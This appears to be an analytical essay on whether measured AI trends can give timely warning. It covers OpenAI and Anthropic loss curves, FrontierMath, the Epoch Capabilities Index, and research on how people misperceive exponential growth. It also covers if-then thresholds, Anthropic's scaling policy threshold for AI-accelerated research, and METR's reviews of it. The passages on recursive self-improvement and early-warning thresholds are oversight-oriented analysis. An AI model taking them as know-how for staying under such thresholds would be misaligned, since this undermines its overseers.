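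Karnofsky's defense seems right to me, but a forecast of "probably by the end of the century" is too imprecise to replace a fire alarm, because it is compatible with AGI next year. Recent figures also support Yudkowsky's point about methods. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is under a fifth of what Grok 4 used a year earlier. Anyone who judged these models by compute alone, as some laws do, would have ranked them too low.

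### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Loss reflects some progress that compute does not, because better algorithms lower it too. Until recently, outsiders could not track it at the leading companies. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

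The chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. With the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of e^0.91, or about 2.5 options for each token. Pachocki's argument for watching this number is that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already put there. He matched levels of loss to what the models could do, in a list that 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, summarizes:

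| Loss on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solutions to one long-open math problem after another |
| 0.68–0.70 | new abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham), which fitted two straight lines to the data, joined at the point that gave the best fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit and could be anywhere from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Going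 from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's last range, would take over three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

The scaling law gives no reason to expect this, because under it the loss falls by less each year if compute grows steadily. With α at 0.05, reducing the loss by 0.156 from about 0.90 in a single year would take about 45 times as much compute. The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from the one in the 2020 paper, but not by enough to make fivefold growth a likely explanation. Unless the measurement is wrong, something besides compute must have improved.

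AI itself is one possible cause. Pachocki writes that models have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and that an avalanche of advances could come as early as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years before fixing the problem around March 2026 and applying two years of ordinary human research at once. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

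Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, gives some support to the catch-up explanation. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If the catch-up explanation is right, part of the sevenfold jump reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate the new rate for years. Some acceleration seems to remain even after allowing for catch-up. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

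Loss also failed to reflect most of the progress of 2023 to 2025, which is a worse problem for a warning. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI made its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on a capability index cited in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that among models with equal loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%), so someone who watched only the loss would have missed roughly half of the improvement.

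### Why one benchmark gives short notice

Benchmark scores measure what models can do, regardless of which stage of training produced the ability, but a single benchmark soon saturates. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, and its top level, Tier 4, is research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

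The whole climb took 14 months. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady improvement in the underlying ability appears as an S-curve, flat at first and then steep. If the log-odds of success rose steadily between those two dates, the best score went from 10% to 90% in about nine months. Three months into the climb, it would have been about 18%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through 5% and 18% would have expected the score to reach 90% in another 17 months, when it was eight months away. Actual scores jump with each new model, which makes the early part of the curve even harder to read.

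Tier 4 scores provide a trend only from July 2025 to September 2026, when models saturated the tier. A high score also doesn't show whether a model can solve famous open problems or only very hard exercises. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as well, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

### Joining many tests into one scale

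A capabilities index keeps the curve going by linking old benchmarks to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a formula much like the one METR uses for time horizons:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and a together by finding the values that best reproduce all the models' scores, rather than by timing people as METR does.

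In a made-up example, model A scores 50% and model B scores 95% on an easy benchmark. On a hard one, B scores 10% and model C scores 60%. If we set a to 1 for both benchmarks, the gap between two models is the difference in their log-odds. B is then 2.9 points above A, and C is 2.6 points above B. So C is 5.5 points above A, even though they have no benchmark in common. We can compare them because B has a score on both benchmarks, and we can keep extending the scale as long as each new benchmark shares some models with the older ones.

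The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, close to what the linear trend predicts. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.2 Pro is about four points wide, equal to three or four months of progress at the 14-point rate.

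The 2024 speed-up appears in more than one index. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability and found that progress had accelerated on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

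An index can also be used to check the loss data. OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI (described by Kinniment and colleagues in an appendix), shows a matching one. Techkoll describes METR's tentative explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for instance by reasoning at greater length. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining since, which would have kept total capability rising at a steady rate.

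A score of 170 doesn't correspond to any particular job or danger. If the trend continues, the best model should reach 170 about ten months after one scores 158.6, but forecasters have to find out separately what such a model could do.

### Early or informative

Compute, training loss and benchmark scores become available at different stages of a model's development. The data center is visible up to two years before training starts, and it limits how large the training run can be. The loss is available once pretraining ends, when the model may still be months from release, but outsiders see it only if the developer publishes it. OpenAI's chart includes one unreleased model, and Anthropic's includes three. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a trained model.

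Forecasters can predict training loss from compute fairly dependably as long as methods stay the same. Predicting abilities from loss is much less dependable, since Pachocki matched the levels to abilities only after the models had shown them. When the chart came out, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, as Mowshowitz records. Pachocki predicts only that the next level will bring something new. For now, forecasters can estimate roughly how large a training run will be two years ahead, but they have to wait and test a model to learn whether it can do an AI researcher's job.

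## The objection that every point on a smooth curve looks ordinary

A forecaster could get every date right and still alarm no one. People react to surprises, and a trend that holds produces few, because each new model performs about as well as anyone following the trend expected. Someone who makes this objection can accept that measured trends inform the people who study them, and still argue that no moment on the curve feels different from the one before.

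Four things could make every point on a smooth curve look ordinary. People get used to each level of ability and compare the next model with the last one. They underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. Forecasters usually draw AI trends on a logarithmic axis, which makes steep growth look like a straight line. And if no point differs much from its neighbor, none of them seems like the right one to act on. Researchers have studied the first three, mostly in the context of weather and COVID-19. The fourth is a logical problem that would remain even for people who understood growth perfectly.

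### GPT-5, a letdown close to trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Expectations were high, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted a picture of the Death Star before the launch. TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception and asks whether the exponential curve has flattened. It quotes the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher, who called this the "Samsung Galaxy era of LLMs" (large language models), in which each new model is only a little better than the last. Calcalist (2025), an Israeli business newspaper, asks whether generative AI is already nearing its limits.

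METR's time-horizon measurements showed no slowdown with GPT-5. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* points out that GPT-5 had the longest time horizon of any model and was "just in line with trends". Other tests showed large gains over the GPT-4 generation. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in late 2023, and GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the benchmarks people cared about at each time, and found dramatic improvements in both.

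Much of the disagreement comes from what people compared GPT-5 with. METR put its time horizon at 137 minutes, well under twice that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 18-fold in the 29 months since GPT-4. People had already seen most of that increase in stages, rather than all at once, because OpenAI released other models in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the jump from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, in the year to April 2025, was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, also says that o1 and o3 shocked people, and describes most other releases since GPT-4 as incremental.

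Hype can lead people to judge progress against a standard higher than anything that has happened. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes the feeling of stalled progress mostly to "expectation inflation", by OpenAI as well as its audience. Careful forecasters can be affected in a similar way. Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility of an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. When GPT-5 fell well short of that, Greenblatt cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, while calculating that horizons had been doubling faster in 2025 than in any earlier period. The update was consistent, since very fast progress had become less likely, but it meant that a year of faster progress than the historical trend left a well-informed reader less worried about the near future.

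GPT-5 is an imperfect test of the objection because its launch went badly for other reasons. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists misleading performance graphs, rate limits, the removal of older models that people liked, and a fault in the system that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. GPT-5 also scored 9.9% on a set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4 scored 16%. With a better launch, a model at the same point on the curve might have been received more warmly.

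### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

The best evidence on resetting expectations comes from a study of posts about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined what people treat as normal when the climate is changing. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week, assuming that people post more about weather they find remarkable. They then compared places and times of year where temperatures had moved further from their 1981–1990 average with those where temperatures had moved less.

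People posted more when a cold week was colder than usual or a hot, humid week was hotter than usual. But if a county had had such weeks for more than five years in a row, the extra posts about cold disappeared, and the effect faded even faster for heat. The pattern fits the idea that people judge what is usual from the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent part of that period.

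To test whether people had stopped remarking on unusual temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Mood was still worse during unusual temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, long after the remarks had stopped. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, in which people come to treat a slowly worsening situation as normal and never correct it, although they would have chosen to avoid it if asked beforehand.

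Moore and colleagues applied the moving baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of the 21st century. The warming was very large relative to 1981–2010, but barely above zero relative to what people would by then regard as normal. On average, 26% of years felt cooler than expected.

The same calculation gives a different result for AI, because AI changes so much faster. If people judged a new model against models from two years earlier, a seven-month doubling time would make its horizon about 11 times as long as the older models', and every new model would be startling. For AI to look ordinary, people have to reset their expectations within months, as those who compared GPT-5 with o3 did. The weather study therefore supports the idea that people can stop noticing a change that still affects them, but it doesn't show whether they adjust fast enough to keep up with AI.

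The study also measures conversation rather than concern or support for a policy. The researchers found only preliminary evidence that the moving baseline affects belief in climate change, and they add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. A serious AI accident would be more like a flood than a warm week, so people who had stopped noticing new models might still react to it.

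### The same warming as temperatures or as ice

How people react to a gradual change also depends on which measurement they see. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, inspired one experiment on this. Residents used to skate there in winter, but the lake had stopped freezing over. Long-term residents felt the loss, even though the town hadn't suffered dramatic floods or fires.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether such yes-or-no data make warming more noticeable. Across the main experiments, 799 participants saw a history of either winter temperatures or lake freezing. For a fictional town, the researchers generated both histories with equally strong trends. People who saw the freezing record judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings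 follow a bell curve, a random person from the freezing group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The result held with data from real lakes.

*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, adds that people who saw the freezing record even thought the temperature had changed more. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden break and agreed more closely on its year, although the underlying trend contained no break. The researchers suggest that this illusion explains part of the effect, though skating may also matter more to people than a mean temperature does.

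AI progress can also be reported as a number or as a yes-or-no fact. A time horizon of 137 minutes is a number, like a temperature, while "an AI solved a problem that no AI had solved" is a yes-or-no fact, like whether a lake froze. The experiment gives some reason to expect people to react more to the second kind, which is one attraction of turning an AI curve into a yes-or-no signal. But the participants only judged how much had changed, and the researchers leave to future work the question of whether anyone would act. A yes-or-no fact about AI can also be harder to interpret. Residents of Princeton know what it means when the lake doesn't freeze, but people disagreed about what AlphaGo's victory meant for AGI.

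### Guessing where exponential growth leads

Even people who notice growth tend to guess badly where it will end up. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. The classic experiments asked people to continue a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. People do multiply at each step, as they should, but by far too little. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarize earlier results with a simple model. If the true growth factor is e^b, people behave as though it were

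α × e^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by 1.22 each time instead of 2.72. Four steps later the true value is about 8,100, and the person expects about 330.

In a 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data would improve people's forecasts. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden several exponentially growing series, and 20 seconds to forecast each one. Some students saw three numbers from a curve (3, 20, 148), and others saw five or seven numbers covering the same range (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). Forecasts got worse the more numbers students saw. Those who saw seven gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this on the theory that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighboring numbers, which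 are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that the public will grow more alarmed as points pile up on METR's chart. AI companies release models often, and with a seven-month doubling time, monthly releases would each improve on the last by only about 10%. But the result applies to people who guess by eye. METR fits its line with a computer, so more models make its estimate better.

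Stating growth as a doubling time, as METR does, also helps. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to predict the spread of a disease and described the same growth in two ways:

| Description of the growth | Share who underestimated it | Median guess | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
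| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Telling people the doubling time brought the median guess close to the truth when growth was slow. When growth was fast, it raised the median guess seventeenfold, but two thirds of people still guessed too low. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 paper by Timmers and Wagenaar, found that people also underestimate growth much less when the same process is presented as a shrinking quantity.

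Correcting the tendency to underestimate exponential growth can change which policies people support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the last study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. One group then guessed the number 15 days ahead directly, while the other worked up to it in three-day steps. The step-by-step group's final guesses were 173% higher, and that group was more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown.

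The remedy is easy to apply to AI. Anyone who knows the doubling time can count forward from five hours to ten, twenty and forty instead of guessing. It is less certain whether this would raise support for action on AI. Earlier attempts had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues think their instructions worked because the virus was in the news and threatened people personally. They also told participants to assume that a specific doubling time was correct, but many people who hear METR's figure doubt that it will last or that it measures anything important.

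### A straight line on a logarithmic chart

In AI forecasting, staying "on trend" means a tenfold increase every 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and every year if it is the 3.6 months reported in late 2026. Yet the phrase sounds as if nothing has happened. A logarithmic axis may encourage this misunderstanding because it gives every doubling the same height. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had a chance to test this on charts that millions of people were looking at.

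For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed US COVID-19 deaths to 2,074 US residents, about half on a linear chart and half on a logarithmic one, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. *The public doesn’t understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, their summary of the experiment, reports that 84% answered correctly from the linear chart and 41% from the logarithmic one, though both groups were about equally confident. The logarithmic group predicted more deaths a week ahead, 71,250 against 63,429 (the actual number was 54,256), but said they were less worried.

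That combination would be a problem for METR's chart if it carried over, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. The difference in worry was small, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between people (p = 0.04, against 0.08 without the adjustment). They suggest the difference arose because deaths were growing more slowly by then, so the logarithmic curve was flattening and looked like a plateau. METR's line has not flattened, and since 2024 it has bent upward. The comprehension question also favored the linear chart, because it was about the size of an increase, which people can read directly from a linear scale.

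Other experiments found no harm or even a benefit. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, gave 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups supported staying at home almost equally and expected to go back to work at almost the same time. The researchers suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen plenty of both charts. People have less settled opinions about AI and have seen fewer charts of it, so a chart of time horizons might influence them more.

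In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) asked 122 volunteers to estimate the number of cases on day 30 of an imaginary epidemic from a chart of its first 20 days. Forecasts from logarithmic charts were more accurate overall, and nearly correct when cases grew by 31% a day on average. The worst forecasts came from linear charts with an axis tall enough for a much more advanced epidemic, because the early growth was squashed against the bottom. A linear chart of AI progress has the same problem. If its axis reaches 40 hours, GPT-5's horizon is less than 6% of the way up, and everything before it is almost invisible.

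The logarithmic chart therefore makes it easier to estimate when models will reach month-long tasks, but harder to see how much the latest model added. It seems unfair to blame the axis for public calm about AI, because the experiments have had conflicting results on whether the scale affects attitudes at all, and a publisher who worries about it can print a linear chart as well.

### The sorites argument for waiting

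Suppose that everyone reads the chart correctly and nobody has forgotten what models could do two years ago. There is still a puzzle about when to act, and it has the form of an ancient one. A sorites argument (from the Greek word for a heap) starts from the observation that taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, and concludes, after enough grains, that a single grain is a heap. For time horizons it runs like this:

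1. A horizon of two seconds was no reason to take costly action.
2. If some horizon is no reason to take costly action, a horizon 1% longer is no reason either.
3. Therefore no horizon is ever a reason to take costly action.

The length of task an AI can complete would grow from two seconds to a 40-hour working week in about 1,120 steps of 1%, and each step looks harmless. That can't be a good reason to ignore them all, because by the same reasoning people should ignore an AI that could do a century of research.

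The second premise sounds right because two horizons 1% apart describe almost identical models, but it is wrong because whether to act also depends on the time remaining, and waiting for the next model uses up some of that time. For example, a response might take 12 months to prepare and have to be ready when models can do month-long tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach that point around the end of May 2027, so preparation has to begin by the end of May 2026, even though the chart for that month may look no different from April's. Waiting until then does no harm. After that, each month of waiting means another month in which models can do these tasks but the response isn't ready. Someone who decides six times to wait one more month is half a year late.

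A defender of waiting can reply that this date depends on the doubling time. At METR's slower long-run rate, preparation can begin as late as August 2027, so reasonable people could choose starting dates more than a year apart. That is a reason to compare the harm of preparing too early with the harm of preparing too late before picking a date, but it doesn't justify never picking one. The weather study's boiling-frog definition describes that error well, since a person who waits step by step ends up in a situation they would have acted to avoid if they had considered it as a whole.

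The objection fails for one person deciding alone, but groups still have trouble coordinating. One government may decide to start in May 2026 and another in September, each for good reasons, and neither can tell from the curve which month the other chose. If a response works only when everyone joins, both may wait for a point that stands out, and a smooth curve doesn't have one. This is the strongest part of the objection because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading a chart, and better data would not remove it.

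### When the curve itself becomes news

Defenders of measured trends reply that people can react to the curve as a whole, even if no single point is remarkable. Someone who never followed AI might see for the first time that horizons have grown from two seconds to several hours, and find this more alarming than any product launch. 80,000 Hours advertised an interview with METR's Beth Barnes as being about "the most important graph in AI right now". By November 2026, an update to METR's data was itself a news story. But people first see the chart at different times, so it doesn't surprise them all at once as an alarm would.

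A change of slope is a better candidate for a shared signal than another point on the same line, because it surprises even people who have followed the trend for years. It can also matter more for decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, agrees with Greenblatt that the exact date of AGI makes little practical difference, but that a big jump in the chance of drastic change within a few years can matter a lot. A steeper line can cause such a jump even in someone who already trusts the trend, whereas another point on the old line can't.

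The change takes time to become visible, though. Suppose the doubling time falls overnight from seven months to three and a half. Seven months later, the horizon has quadrupled instead of doubling, so the newest model is only a factor of two above the old trend. Until then, people can attribute the difference to an unusually good model or a measurement error. In August 2025, the chart could reasonably be read in two ways. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that recent progress might have been faster than the long-term trend. Greenblatt, using much the same data that month, thought that o3 might have been a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the old rate.

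A new slope can also become normal. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the points will lie on another straight line, and forecasters will say the next model is on trend.

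## Thresholds fixed in advance on a measured curve

If no point on a smooth curve stands out, people can pick one in advance. For example, two governments might promise to start preparing when METR publishes a 50% time horizon above 160 hours, roughly a working month. Publication would then give them a signal on a particular day, even though the trend is gradual. Neither government would have to find the result startling or guess how the other interprets it, because both would have already announced what they will do.

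This also answers the sorites argument. A horizon of 161 hours is hardly more dangerous than one of 159, so the exact line is arbitrary. The voting age is arbitrary in the same way, but it works because everyone uses the same one and it is roughly in the right place.

People who work on AI policy call such a promise an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, its developer will do Y. People who disagree about when a model will be able to do X can sign the same commitment, because the developer doesn't have to do Y until then. A person who expects X in 2028 can therefore agree to it with someone who thinks X is thirty years away and expects the developer to have to do nothing before then.

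### What a threshold needs

The measured quantity has to be defined precisely enough that two people with the same data get the same answer. This is hard for growth rates, because a rate is fast or slow only compared with some earlier period. METR's time horizon was recently doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 1.8 times as fast as METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 (196.5 days), but only 1.2 times as fast as its estimate for the period since 2023 (130.8 days). A threshold of "twice the old rate" would look close or distant depending on which period set the old rate.

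People also have to trust whoever takes the measurement. That is difficult with AI, because the companies with the best data also have the most to lose from an unwelcome result.

Measurements near the line will be uncertain, so the parties need a rule for that too. With a threshold at 13 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed it and then uncrossed it when METR corrected the model's horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12. One solution is to decide beforehand how probable a crossing has to be. Suppose that responding to a false crossing costs F, and that failing to respond to a real one costs M. If p is the probability that the crossing is real, responding is better on average when

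p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real crossing is four times as bad as responding to a false one, people should respond once the probability of a crossing passes 20%. Anyone who waits until it passes 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

Finally, the response has to be binding. If the parties can still decide what to do once the threshold is crossed, the threshold only delays the argument they would have had without it.

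### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have already set thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the AI companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws.

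These laws meet two of the requirements well, because developers can count operations, usually before training starts, and the duties are binding. But crossing a threshold alarms nobody, because the main result is paperwork. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 50 times the compute of the EU's threshold, and at fivefold growth a year the largest training runs go from the EU's threshold to California's in about 17 months. Compute thresholds also miss progress that comes from better methods, which is why most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below the American thresholds.

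### From a pause pledge to a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold is closer to an alarm, because it concerns the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development. It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. According to GovAI, the original version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to take the costly step of pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

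Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Semafor describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and cites an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors moved ahead. Anthropic gives the same reason in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections determine how fast development goes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

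The policy still contains thresholds. In the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, a model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration". The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

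Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, it would gain 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year.

A factor of two therefore implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27 times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in this way and allows for a speedup in algorithms of two to three times. She then assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

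progress on algorithms ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, doubling that progress takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times the labor. At the threshold, it would be as if every researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day.

Estimates of researchers' productivity therefore can't substitute for the quantity in the policy. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa concluded that if this code was as good as the earlier code, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree. Even if he was right, Anthropic could have been well short of its threshold, and the policy warns against confusing productivity with the quantity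 it uses.

Anthropic has conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording of the definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it excluded the case where overall progress stays constant or slows but would be dramatically slower without AI. It did so because the threshold is meant to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI progress faster and faster.

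### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Doubts about Anthropic's assessments predate the July wording. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Later that month it published its first Risk Report, arguing that the risk of catastrophe from such a model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

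The second Risk Report came out in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic was also less confident in its verdict than before, because its models were saturating the tests used to reach it.

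METR read a private version of the same report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

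In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR barely disagreed about the number, but Anthropic reported whether its best estimate was above 2, while METR asked whether the true value might be. METR's standard makes more sense for a warning, because the purpose is to prepare before the danger is certain. The policy requires only that it be "plausible" that AI caused the doubling, and doesn't state how probable the doubling itself has to be.

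### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR released a second, larger study on how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists their sources as about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for the data analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

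The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR could date each unreleased model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. It then compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
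|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including the redacted evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its former pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

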